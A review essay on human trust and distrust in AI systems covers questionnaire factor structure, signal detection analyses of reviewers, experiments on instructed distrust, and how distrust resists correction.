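### Opinions inside a neural network

In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) apply subjective logic to neural networks, which compute their answers by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Their system runs alongside the network, with one "trust node" for each unit. It attaches an opinion to every input, every learned parameter and, finally, the prediction. The researchers call the three parts of an opinion trust, distrust and uncertainty.

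The proposition is always that reliable evidence supports the quantity. A correct prediction can therefore receive little trust, for instance if the network learned from corrupted data. Ouattara and colleagues stress that the opinion about a prediction is not the probability that it is correct. A clinician who read a trust score of 0.9 as "90% likely to be right" would misunderstand it.

At each node, the system discounts the opinion of each input by the opinion of the matching parameter, then combines the results. Ouattara and colleagues report that their system can flag accurate predictions that depend on parameters learned from corrupted data, and can detect images that an attacker has altered with a patch. But they say that detecting corrupted or unfamiliar inputs depends mostly on the opinions about inputs, which users have to supply.

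Their discounting has the same effect as in the judge's case. They say that mislabelled or poisoned training data should lead to distrust, but with this discounting, unreliable parameters can only lower the trust in a prediction and raise its uncertainty. Suppose an input is fully trusted, (1, 0, 0), while the opinion about the parameter is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) because many training labels were wrong. By Jøsang's rule, the result is (0.2, 0, 0.8). An engineer who looked only at this output would see mostly ignorance and no distrust, as if she were in B's position, although she has evidence of a particular fault. She would have to look at the opinions about the parameters to find that evidence.

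## Whether trust and distrust are one scale or two

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires, and they must decide whether to report one score or two. If distrust is the low end of trust, one score is enough. Otherwise, a single score may hide the difference between clinician B, who is neutral about the X-ray system, and clinician C, who distrusts it on children's X-rays.

*Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes two models of how trust and distrust are related. In the one-dimensional model, they are opposite ends of a single scale. In the two-dimensional model, each has its own scale and they can vary independently. The common view among philosophers, that trust and distrust are contraries, fits neither model exactly, because it allows a person to hold neither attitude towards the same party about the same matter, but not both.

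| Model | Can a person have neither attitude? | Can a person have both about the same matter? | If trust is low, distrust is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | Only at a midpoint, if the scale has one | No | High |
| Exclusive states with a gap | Yes | No | High or low |
| Two dimensions | Yes | Yes | High or low |

### Four combinations

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed the two-dimensional model in *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities* to explain how people can trust and distrust each other at the same time. They combined high and low trust with high and low distrust in a four-cell grid. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) adapted the grid to AI in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, using a chatbot that writes good poems but is bad at finding scientific literature.

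| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A user has read many of its good poems and seen none of its mistakes | A user has seen both the good poems and the wrong references |
| **Low trust** | A user is meeting the chatbot for the first time | A user has seen only the wrong references, and double-checks everything |

The user with high trust and high distrust is the best informed of the four kinds of user, because they have seen the AI write good poems and give wrong references. A user who has seen only the good poems may accept wrong references, while seeing only wrong references may lead a user to reject good poems.

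Supporters of the two-dimensional model also argue that trust and distrust feel different. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) traces this argument to Luhmann, who thought trust was calm while distrust came with stronger, negative emotions. Lewicki and his co-authors linked trust to hope, faith and confidence, and distrust to fear, scepticism and cynicism. Scharowski and Perrig also cite brain-imaging research that associates trust with brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

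These differences are weak evidence for two scales. Shivering and sweating use different bodily mechanisms, but both are responses to temperature, which is a single scale.

### The case for a single scale

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis defended the one-scale model in 2007. According to Scharowski and Perrig, they were replying to McKnight and Chervany, who had written that most trust theorists regarded trust and distrust as both separate constructs and opposites. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis answered that if the two are opposites, treating them separately gains little. They also complained that researchers who claimed to study distrust had merely reversed the scoring of questions about trust.

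The first argument works only if everyone who lacks trust also distrusts. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis accept this, since they equate a complete lack of trust with distrust. On that view, B distrusts the X-ray system on her first morning, which is hard to accept.

Their complaint about measurement is more serious. If a distrust score is only a reversed trust score, it can't provide evidence that distrust is a separate attitude.

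### The Jian questionnaire

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI was written for automation. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 as the Trust between People and Automation scale. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable (for example, that the system is dependable) and five are unfavourable (for example, that it is deceptive).

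Jian and her co-authors treated the questionnaire as a single scale because they found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between ratings of trust and distrust. At −1, either rating would perfectly predict the other. Researchers who follow them reverse the five unfavourable answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Others score trust and distrust separately.

A single average can give the same score to a user with no view of the system and a user who is worried about it. Suppose B answers 1 to every statement because she has no view of the system. After the reversal of the distrust statements, her average is 3.5. A worried user who averages 4 on the trust statements and 5.2 on the distrust statements before the reversal also gets 3.5.

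Researchers use factor analysis to investigate how many underlying attitudes a questionnaire measures. If people's answers to several statements rise and fall together, a shared cause, called a factor, may explain why. Each statement has a loading, which measures how closely the answers to it follow the factor. In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two statements is the product of their standardised loadings. Researchers compare the predicted correlations with the observed ones, and if the match is poor, they may try a model with more factors.

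Researchers usually drop a distinction between two factors if they are almost perfectly correlated. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which used a different questionnaire about trust in AI, reported a correlation of 0.966 between the factors for benevolence and integrity. Separating the two hardly improved the fit, so the researchers merged them. Jian and her co-authors found correlations that were about as strong, but negative.

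Later studies did not support the single scale. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) reports that Spain and co-authors found separate trust and distrust factors when they tested the questionnaire on automation in 2008. A small study in 2023 found the same for an AI system that valued real estate, but that system always behaved in a trustworthy way.

### An experiment with good and bad AI

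Scharowski and colleagues therefore tested the questionnaire on both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, in which one system performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

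After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system", and rated how risky the scene was. The table gives the average ratings.

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Good vehicle | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Bad vehicle | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Trust involves accepting a risk, but people who watched the good chatbot reported almost no risk. Their trust score of 4.57 may therefore be closer to a judgement that the chatbot answers easy questions correctly than to trust.

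Scharowski and colleagues then compared the fit of a one-factor model and a two-factor model using RMSEA, SRMR and CFI. RMSEA and SRMR measure how far a model's predictions are from the data, so lower values are better. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the statements are unrelated, and its best value is 1.

| Measure | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
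| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The two-factor model fits better on every measure, although its RMSEA is still well outside the desired range. The loadings show that the single factor in the one-factor model mostly reflects trust and poorly explains the correlations among the distrust answers. The one-factor model predicts a correlation of only 0.39 between calling the AI deceptive and being suspicious of it, whereas the two-factor model predicts 0.61. For pairs of trust statements, the two models predict almost the same correlations.

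The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much more weakly than in the original study. Inconsistent answers weaken any correlation, and a standard correction for this, using the reliabilities that Scharowski and colleagues report, gives about −0.77, which is strong but still consistent with trust and distrust being two separate attitudes.

Part of the relationship between trust and distrust comes from the videos, because a bad performance tends to lower trust and raise distrust in everyone who sees it. The means and spreads in the four groups imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Within such a group, a person's level of trust would therefore be a rather poor guide to their level of distrust.

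The averages, however, fit the one-scale model. The bad chatbot scored 2.57 points lower than the good one on trust and 2.50 points higher on distrust. For the vehicle, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. But the other models could predict this too, because each video showed a system that was either consistently good or consistently bad, and nobody saw the same system both succeed and fail.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate separate scores for trust and distrust, without reversing any answers, and never combine the two scores. They also want researchers to check that the questionnaire works in each new study. In their 2024 account of the same experiment, they were less favourable to the two-factor version, which they judged somewhat acceptable only after removing some statements.

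### Whether the second factor is an artefact

The two factors might reflect how the statements are worded rather than two separate attitudes. All the distrust statements are unfavourable and all the trust statements are favourable. If people respond differently to unfavourable statements than to favourable ones, the unfavourable statements will cluster together whatever they are about.

Scharowski and Perrig describe several ways in which this can happen:

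- Careless people may tick the same number all the way down, and so agree that a system is both dependable and deceptive. In one study they cite, 10% of respondents answering carelessly was enough to distort the factors.
- Careful people may not read a statement as the opposite that the researcher intended.
- People with no strong opinion may choose answers near the middle for both kinds of statement, which can look like moderate trust combined with moderate distrust.

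The favourable and unfavourable statements in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy products are to use, also formed two factors. Lewis and Sauro saw no theoretical reason to separate them, so they recommended treating the questionnaire as a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their own result, but reply that trust and distrust, unlike the two usability factors, are distinct in theory. This is a good reason to look for two factors, but it can't show that the two they found are trust and distrust rather than a product of the wording.

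The better fit of the two-factor model doesn't resolve the objection either, because an effect of wording would also improve it. The earlier studies used the same statements, so they don't resolve it. Scharowski and colleagues did remove participants who failed simple attention checks or said their own answers were unreliable. This excludes some careless answers, but it doesn't address ambiguity or middling answers.

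The content of the statements partly answers the charge by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis that the distrust statements just reverse the trust statements. "Deceptive" is not the opposite of "dependable", because a system can be undependable without deceiving anyone. But C distrusts the X-ray system because he thinks it is bad at finding children's fractures, not because he thinks it is deceptive or underhanded, so he might score low on some of the distrust statements. The second factor may reflect suspected malice more than distrust in general.

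Scharowski and colleagues also report that trust and distrust relate differently to emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. If distrust were exactly the reverse of trust, the two correlations in each pair should be the same size.

However, a tendency to choose high numbers could produce the same pattern. Someone with this habit would report more trust, distrust, positive emotion and negative emotion. That would strengthen the two positive correlations and weaken the two negative ones.

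An experiment that changed one score without changing the other would be much stronger evidence for two scales, because all participants answer the same wording, whatever evidence they have seen. Scharowski and colleagues mention research finding that some website features contributed to trust and others to distrust. In their own study, the videos changed both scores by about the same amount.

### A questionnaire for generative AI

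Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a questionnaire for systems that produce text, images and other content. They reduced 72 statements to 22 using answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States, then tested the result on another 1,426 people. The statements formed four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. This four-factor model fit the data well (RMSEA = 0.055, CFI = 0.956).

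Sun and colleagues treat perceived risk as distrust and conclude that trust and distrust are separate. But all five statements in the perceived risk factor are unfavourable and all the others are favourable, so the new questionnaire is open to the same objection as the old one. A negative word is not enough to put a statement in the distrust factor, however. Most of the benevolence statements contain the word "not", for instance that the AI would not think the user's concerns were silly, and they did not cluster with perceived risk.

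"Perceived risk" is also a questionable name for distrust. Four of its five statements concern suspicion, deceit or harm, but the other says only that interacting with AI is risky. A person who trusts a system in the full sense could agree with that, because people must notice a risk before they can accept it.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the 1,426 people into six groups based on how similar their answers were. More than half (53.7%) combined high trust with low perceived risk, and 4.6% combined low trust with high perceived risk. Another 3.7%, about 53 people, scored high on both. Sun and colleagues take this small group as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist.

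That may be right, but people who agree with nearly everything would end up in the same group, and attention checks would catch only some of them. Among the 24.7% with moderate scores on every factor, some may have mixed experience, but others may be more like B, with no firm view and a habit of choosing the middle.

Another 7.4% had moderate trust in the AI's competence but low affective trust. Sun and colleagues call them "uncertain distrusters" but describe them as unfamiliar with AI and low in distrust. By that description, many of them belong in the neutral state.

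### Trust and distrust on Reddit

Reddit posts avoid the problem of questionnaire wording because people write them in their own words. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* covers 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. The researchers paid people on an online platform to label a sample of posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. They kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three of five labelers agreed, then used a language model to label the whole collection.

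| Label | Share of the posts labelled by people | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 36% | 31% |
| Distrust | 44% | 26% |
| Both | 3% | 1% |
| Neither | 17% | 41% |

If these labels are accurate, people very rarely express trust and distrust together. But the 1% is probably too low, because in a test the model found only 15% of the posts that people had labelled "both". The human labels may also miss some mixed posts, because people are most likely to disagree about these and the researchers discarded posts without a majority label.

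A single post also doesn't show everything its writer thinks. The same person may express trust in one post by praising a chatbot's explanations and distrust in another by complaining about its mistakes. The "neither" label doesn't identify people in the neutral state, since it also covers posts that only pass on news.

Above all, the study can't show that trust and distrust are distinct, because the researchers assumed they were when they wrote the instructions. They defined the two separately and gave people a separate label for each. If trust and distrust were ends of one scale, the labels would have looked much the same, with "neither" for posts near the middle.

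The categories within each label suggest a single scale. The dimensions of trust include competence, reliability and benevolence, and those of distrust include their opposites, incompetence, unreliability and malevolence. Only deception has no obvious counterpart. The researchers also count unfamiliarity as a dimension of distrust if it makes a person doubtful, so they might count B as distrusting a system if she posted that she was unsure about it because it was new to her.

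### Different matters and the same matter

The two-dimensional model is compatible with the philosophers' view, despite seeming to contradict it, because its grid describes a whole relationship, which usually involves many matters. One party can trust the other on some matters and distrust it on others. Scharowski and Perrig repeat an example from McKnight and Chervany, in which Roosevelt and Stalin both trusted and distrusted each other as allies in the Second World War. They also suggest that a person might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to play chess.

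The one-scale model can allow it too, if each task has its own scale. Suppose C's attitude to the X-ray system, on a scale from −1 to +1, is 0.8 for adults and −0.6 for children. If he fills in a questionnaire about "the AI" in general, he may think of adults and agree that it is dependable, then think of children and agree that he is suspicious of it. He would then score high on both trust and distrust, although he has only one attitude to each task. High scores on both therefore don't refute the one-scale model unless the statements are all about the same task.

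It is harder to explain how trust and distrust can coexist when both concern the same matter. People can have mixed feelings about one thing, as smokers who are trying to quit often do about cigarettes. A passenger in an automated vehicle might feel both hope and fear about whether it will stop at the next crossing. But if trust is the belief that it will stop, and distrust is the belief that it won't, holding both would be inconsistent. People are sometimes inconsistent, so logic alone can't rule out the two-dimensional model.

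### A result that would settle the dispute

An experiment could distinguish the three models by giving people different evidence about one system's performance on one task, then asking them all about that task. One group would see no results, and another would see equal numbers of successes and failures. The failures must have no visible pattern, because otherwise participants could trust the system with some cases and distrust it with others, as C does.

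| Model | Group with no evidence | Group with mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One scale with a midpoint | Near the middle | Near the middle |
| Exclusive states with a gap | Low trust and low distrust | At most one of the two is high |
| Two dimensions | Low trust and low distrust | High trust and high distrust |

To deal with the artefact objection, the questionnaire would need favourable and unfavourable statements about both attitudes:

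1. I am confident that the system will mark the fracture.
2. I am not confident that the system will mark the fracture.
3. I suspect that the system will miss the fracture.
4. I do not suspect that the system will miss the fracture.

If trust and distrust are separate, the two statements about confidence should form one factor and the two about suspicion another. If instead the two favourable statements (1 and 4) or the two containing "not" (2 and 4) clustered together, the factors would be a product of the wording.

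B would agree with the second and fourth statements, since she is neither confident nor suspicious. A sample with many people like her could therefore produce two genuine factors even if nobody both trusted and distrusted the system. Two factors would be evidence against a single scale, but they wouldn't show which of the other two models is correct.

The two-dimensional model would be right if many people in the group that saw mixed results were both confident and suspicious about the same task, and relied on the system while checking it more than the group with no evidence did. If high scores on both trust and distrust disappeared once the questions named a single task, while the group with no evidence still scored low on both, trust and distrust would be mutually exclusive, but a person could have neither.

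## Whether distrust helps people catch AI errors

Peters and Visser predict that people will rely on AI more appropriately if they have some distrust of it as well as trust. Trust makes people willing to use a system, but it doesn't help them recognise its wrong outputs. Peters and Visser expect distrust to help with this because it makes people wary and leads them to monitor the system.

They call distrust healthy if a person is critical of a system's outputs without refusing to use it at all. Ideally, people would decline to rely on AI "if, and only if, it would be wrong to rely". A clinician who rejected everything the X-ray system produced would never accept an error, but would also lose all its correct answers. So the prediction is that distrust helps people tell wrong outputs from right ones, not just that they reject more outputs.

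### Distrust and the search for alternatives

The prediction draws on psychological experiments in which distrust changed how people think. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004), in *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, showed people a word with a cue for trust or distrust. The word "dark" brought "night" to mind with the trust cue but "light" with the distrust cue, although the cue had nothing to do with the word. Mayo, in *Cognition is a matter of trust*, calls this tendency to think of alternatives a distrust mindset.

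The same three researchers later tested whether distrust also helps people work out unfamiliar rules. In one experiment in *The value of distrust* (2008), participants predicted an outcome from two cues and learned the right answer after each attempt. Predicting job success from motivation and education is an example of such a task. For some participants, both cues raised the outcome, which is what people usually expect. For others, one cue raised it and the other lowered it. The researchers predicted that trust would help in the first case and distrust in the second, and they found that distrust made people more sensitive to unexpected rules.

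In *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014) studied how people test their own ideas. They told participants that the series 2-4-6 follows a rule, and asked them to guess the rule and then write six series to test the guess. Most people guess "add two" and try series that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12. The real rule is only that the numbers increase, so these tests never expose the mistake. A negative test, such as 8-10-18, doesn't fit the guess, so it can show that the guess is wrong.

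In one study, 38 students first looked at a photograph of a face, supposedly for a memory task. Of those who saw an untrustworthy face, 60% wrote at least one negative test, compared with 17% of those who saw a trustworthy one. Six of the 20 students in the distrust group then found the rule, compared with one of the 18 in the trust group. This last difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and with so few participants, the true difference could easily be much smaller.

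A larger study of 347 people used a questionnaire about trust in others instead of a face. Among the least trusting quarter, 69% wrote at least one negative test, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. People who wrote a negative test were far more likely to find the rule (17% against 1%), but the least trusting quarter did not find it significantly more often than the most trusting. The evidence that distrust changes how people check is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them right more often.

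These results are also hard to apply to AI, because the number task is built so that the obvious answer is wrong, whereas a good AI system's answer is usually right. The reasoning in *The value of distrust* implies that distrustful people should do worse when things are as they seem. Mayo and colleagues likewise warn that distrust may hurt performance on other tasks, for example by leading people to see meanings that nobody intended.

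Whether people think of an AI system as a person or a thing also matters. According to Schul, Mayo and colleagues (2007), in *How people cope with uncertainty due to chance or deception*, people handle uncertainty differently when its cause isn't human, admitting that they don't know and trying to concentrate on the most informative evidence. Clinician C, who distrusts the X-ray system when the patient is a child, doesn't think it is trying to fool him, so studies of deceptive faces may be a poor guide to what he will do.

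Distrust doesn't consistently make people resist advice. In an experiment described in *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making*, people who expected a source of information to harm them more often held back from deciding, and decided more accurately, than people who expected it to help. But in a second experiment, people who had just recalled an experience of distrust were more willing to take advice than people who had recalled one of trust. A distrustful frame of mind is evidently different from distrust of a particular adviser.

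### Catching errors and rejecting good outputs

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to recognise errors from a general tendency to reject outputs. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

The theory supposes that each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that she rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Her suspicion varies from one output to the next. It follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones, which is centred higher if she has any ability to recognise errors. Two numbers then describe her:

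- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The distance between the two curves, d′, measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. The position of her threshold, c, is negative if she tends to reject outputs and positive if she tends to accept them.

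Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The table compares three reviewers.

| Reviewer | H | F | Errors caught, of 20 | Good outputs rejected, of 80 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general tendency | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Blanket distrust | 0.95 | 0.49 | 19 | 39 | 1.68 | −0.81 |
| Distrust of one kind of case | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

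The reviewer with blanket distrust is no better than the first at recognising errors. She just rejects outputs more readily, so she catches three more errors but also rejects 23 more good outputs. This could still be sensible if accepting an error does at least eight times as much harm as rejecting a good output, but it probably isn't if rejecting an output means repeating a long piece of work.

The third reviewer knows that most of the errors concern children. Of the 20 outputs about children, 16 are wrong. She rejects all 20 and accepts everything else. This requires no skill at reading X-rays, and she does much better than the first reviewer, but she misses the four errors in adults.

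Blanket distrust could also raise d′ if it made reviewers look harder and looking harder helped them tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Peters and Visser's prediction depends on something like this. A study that reports only how many errors people caught can't test that prediction, because a lower threshold alone would increase the number.

### An experiment on telling people to distrust

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested the prediction with 131 people, 61 of them students in a laboratory and 70 online. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, working out the rules about colour, curvature and proportions from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday things were real photographs or AI-generated. The three best performers received a bonus, €40 in the laboratory, so that participants had something to lose by following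 bad advice.

Participants first classified 216 images alone. In a second session they classified the same images with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the advice to control how often it was wrong. It was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, before returning to 90% for the last three.

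Before the second session, the researchers told both groups that the AI had done very well in a test but might make some errors. They told the neutral group to use its classifications. They told the distrust group that some errors might be obvious to humans, and that intuition was a useful guide to the others. They also told this group to use the AI cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The two instructions were therefore fairly similar, and the neutral one leaned towards trust.

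Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well people told two kinds of image apart, such as real and fake, not how well they recognised wrong advice. They estimated d′ with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. To allow for differences in ability, they subtracted each person's d′ without advice from their d′ with advice.

Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group (95% interval 0.82 to 0.95) and by 0.85 in the distrust group (0.78 to 0.93). According to the abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the discussion describes no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits these overlapping intervals better. Only one of the four experiments, a laboratory task with shapes, showed a benefit, and the effect was reversed in the online version of the same task.

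Right advice helped the distrust group less than it helped the neutral group, by 0.13 on the d′ scale, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. Wrong advice may have harmed the distrust group slightly less, but that difference could well be zero. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the distrust instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most and caused some under-reliance.

Their counts of accepted and rejected advice also allow the calculation described above for reviewers. In the table, a hit is a rejection of wrong advice.

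| | Distrust instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Right advice rejected (F) | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| d′ | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The distrust group rejected slightly more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and was hardly any better at telling them apart. People in both groups accepted wrong advice almost half the time.

The same counts show why distrust could do little to improve accuracy in this task. People were right about 66% of the time on their own and 79% with advice, while the advice was right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted all of it would have done about as well as the average participant. In the six blocks where the advice was 90% accurate, most people would probably have done better by questioning it less. Distrust was useful mainly in the middle three blocks, and participants weren't told when those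 began.

### Why the instruction had so little effect

Peters and Scharlau had not expected a large effect, because they changed only what participants heard or read at the start. In his dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) considers whether participants ignored this information. He thinks they at least took in its general tone, since laboratory participants heard it and then read it, and online participants had to summarise it in their own words. He also suggests that their experience of the advice, which was equally accurate in both groups, may have influenced them more than what the researchers had told them beforehand.

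The instruction may not have produced much distrust in the first place. Participants rated how much they trusted and distrusted the advice five times during the second session, on a seven-point scale. The distrust group's average distrust was only about 0.16 points higher, with an interval from 0.14 points lower to 0.46 points higher. If the groups distrusted the advice about equally, their similar performance is weak evidence about whether distrust helps.

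The ratings did change after the advice got worse, but Peters and Scharlau are inconsistent about the direction. In the abstract, they report that trust rose and distrust fell, but in the results, discussion and conclusion they report the opposite, as does Peters in his dissertation. The signs of the estimates in their tables, read in the usual way, match the abstract, though a fall in trust would be less surprising. They have put their data online, so other researchers could check which direction is right.

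The ratings, whether they rose or fell, changed clearly only after the accuracy of the advice had fallen well below 75%, and they didn't return to their original level when the advice improved. Performance returned to its level before the errors, a d′ of about 2.0. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to do better than before, because they would have learned to look out for wrong advice.

People who reported more distrust were less misled by wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26). Distrust would produce this pattern if it made people more likely to reject advice in general without helping them recognise errors. Distrust had no clear relation to overall performance. These correlations don't establish causation, because people who were good at the task may have needed the advice less and noticed more of its mistakes.

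### General and specific warnings

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the notices on chatbots that say answers may be wrong and users should check them. They suggest these notices may do little to change how people use the answers. They report that Metzger and co-authors found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. Bo and co-authors, however, found that disclaimers reduced over-reliance. Their disclaimer stayed visible throughout the conversation, which Peters and Scharlau think may explain the difference.

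The image experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots. A reminder to check could be more useful to chatbot users, because they can often look up a fact or open a reference, whereas checking an image means looking at it again. A fall in over-reliance also does not show by itself that a disclaimer worked as intended, because people who became suspicious of every answer would accept fewer wrong ones too.

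An identical notice under every answer does not show which answers are wrong. If readers only become more suspicious, they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. They can get better at recognising errors only if the notice leads them to find out something new. Peters observes that disclaimers also shift responsibility onto the user, and they do this whether or not anyone checks more carefully.

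A specific warning contains some of the missing information. If a chatbot writes good summaries but often invents scientific references, the warning "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to both kinds of work. From "This chatbot often invents references, so look each one up", the user learns which part of an answer to suspect and what to do about it. A user who follows this warning is like the reviewer who rejected only the outputs about children, except that she can also keep the real references because she looks each one up.

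Specific warnings also have drawbacks. A user warned about a chatbot's references may check every one but take the rest of the answer for granted, and miss a wrong date that she would otherwise have noticed. Warnings can also become outdated. If the developers fix the references but leave the warning in place, users will waste time checking them, and if the chatbot starts to fail at something else, users will look for errors in the wrong place.

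The instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiment couldn't have been specific, because the researchers chose at random which advice would be wrong, so the AI had no particular trouble with any type of shape or picture. Peters suggests that future experiments make the AI fail systematically on one type of image and test whether warnings help people see the pattern. He also proposes comparing warnings that appear at random with warnings that appear just before an error.

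An experiment along these lines could make the AI fail mostly on red shapes, and give one group no warning, another a general warning and a third a warning about red shapes. Researchers would need to record H and F separately for red shapes and for the others:

- If the general warning only makes people more suspicious, both H and F should rise for shapes of every colour, and d′ should stay the same.
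- If the specific warning works, people should reject more advice about red shapes and no more about the rest. Their overall d′ should rise, because that is where most of the errors are.
- If the specific warning makes people careless elsewhere, H should fall for the other shapes.

### Distrust that people form from evidence

A study that instructs people to be sceptical can test whether they behave that way and whether doing so helps them, but not what happens when someone has their own reason for distrust. C learned from the missed fractures he saw which films to worry about and what kind of mistake to look for. Being told to stay cautious could not have taught him either.

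The face experiments have the same limitation. *The value of distrust* distinguishes focused distrust, which has a particular target, from unfocused distrust. A photograph of an untrustworthy stranger produces the unfocused kind. C's distrust is focused, so it could lead him to examine one kind of film more carefully without making him doubt everything else.

Participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment encountered real AI errors during the middle blocks but were no better at using the AI's advice afterwards. Because the errors followed no pattern, participants could have learned at most that the AI was wrong more often than they had thought, and that was out of date as soon as its accuracy recovered. The result is therefore weak evidence against the usefulness of distrust based on a real pattern of failure.

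People may also react to an error without recognising it. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) measured people's visual attention while they looked at images with labels that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong labels reduced the amount of visual information people could process, but the researchers found no sign that this helped people judge whether the labels were correct.

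Even well-founded distrust helps less when people lack the skill to check the AI's advice. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may help only people who know the subject, though they did not test whether their participants could judge the quality of the advice. If C can't see a hairline fracture himself, he might do better to pass the child's X-ray to a radiologist. To do that, he only needs to know that the system performs poorly on children's X-rays.

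Researchers could test whether the source of distrust matters by letting one group discover a systematic fault from the AI's mistakes and telling another group about it. If both groups then rejected the same advice, a good warning could replace experience. The group that saw the mistakes might catch more errors because they had learned what the errors look like. But they might also reject more good advice if a few vivid failures had made them suspicious of everything the AI produced.

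## How distrust spreads and resists correction

Distrust that begins with good evidence can outlast that evidence or spread beyond it. If the developers repair the X-ray system, clinician C may still distrust it with children, and he may start to distrust the hospital's other software as well. Karen Jones described both tendencies in 2013. As D'Cruz explains, she calls distrust "recalcitrant" when it persists even though the person now believes the other party is trustworthy, and she calls its spread to neighbouring targets "spillover".

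If C's distrust were recalcitrant, he would read the new test results, sincerely agree that the system now finds children's fractures, and still be too anxious to rely on it. If he instead doubts the results because he thinks the developers tested too few films, his distrust still has a reason, and testing more films could remove it.

Distrust can also affect how people interpret new evidence. If a man you distrust returns a borrowed drill early, you may suspect he is about to ask for something bigger. Trudy Govier observes that when we distrust someone, we tend to treat even good behaviour as misleading. Victoria McGeer similarly holds that trust and distrust shape how we understand events, in ways that reinforce the attitude we already have.

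That suspicion requires someone with a motive, so it is harder to apply to software. But C could still dismiss the system's success by saying that the fracture was obvious. Sometimes he would be right, because finding an obvious fracture is weak evidence that the system can find faint ones. He would be wrong to discount every success while excusing no miss, however hard the film was to read. A radiologist could prevent this by grading the difficulty of each film before anyone sees the system's marks.

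Suspicion of the developer's motives is harder to correct. If C thinks the company tuned the system to pass tests, he may see perfect results as part of the deception. Unlike doubts about competence in one task, this suspicion also gives him reason to doubt the company's other products.

### Distrust that prevents its own correction

Among people, unjustified distrust can be self-confirming. D'Cruz says that people who feel they can do nothing to earn trust lose the incentive to try. They also get no chance to show others, or themselves, that they deserve it. Clinicians' distrust of a model doesn't demoralise it, but can likewise leave no opportunity to gather evidence in its favour.

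If C switches the system off for children, he will no longer see its misses or its successes, so his opinion will stay the same whether or not the developers have repaired the system. Misplaced trust is easier to correct as long as someone notices the errors, because a person who keeps using a bad system keeps encountering them.

Suppose clinicians stop using a system if it misses at least two of the first ten fractures they see. If the system catches nineteen in twenty fractures, about 9% of clinicians would still abandon it because of bad luck and, having stopped, would never discover their mistake. If it catches only half, about 1% would continue using it, but they would soon see more misses.

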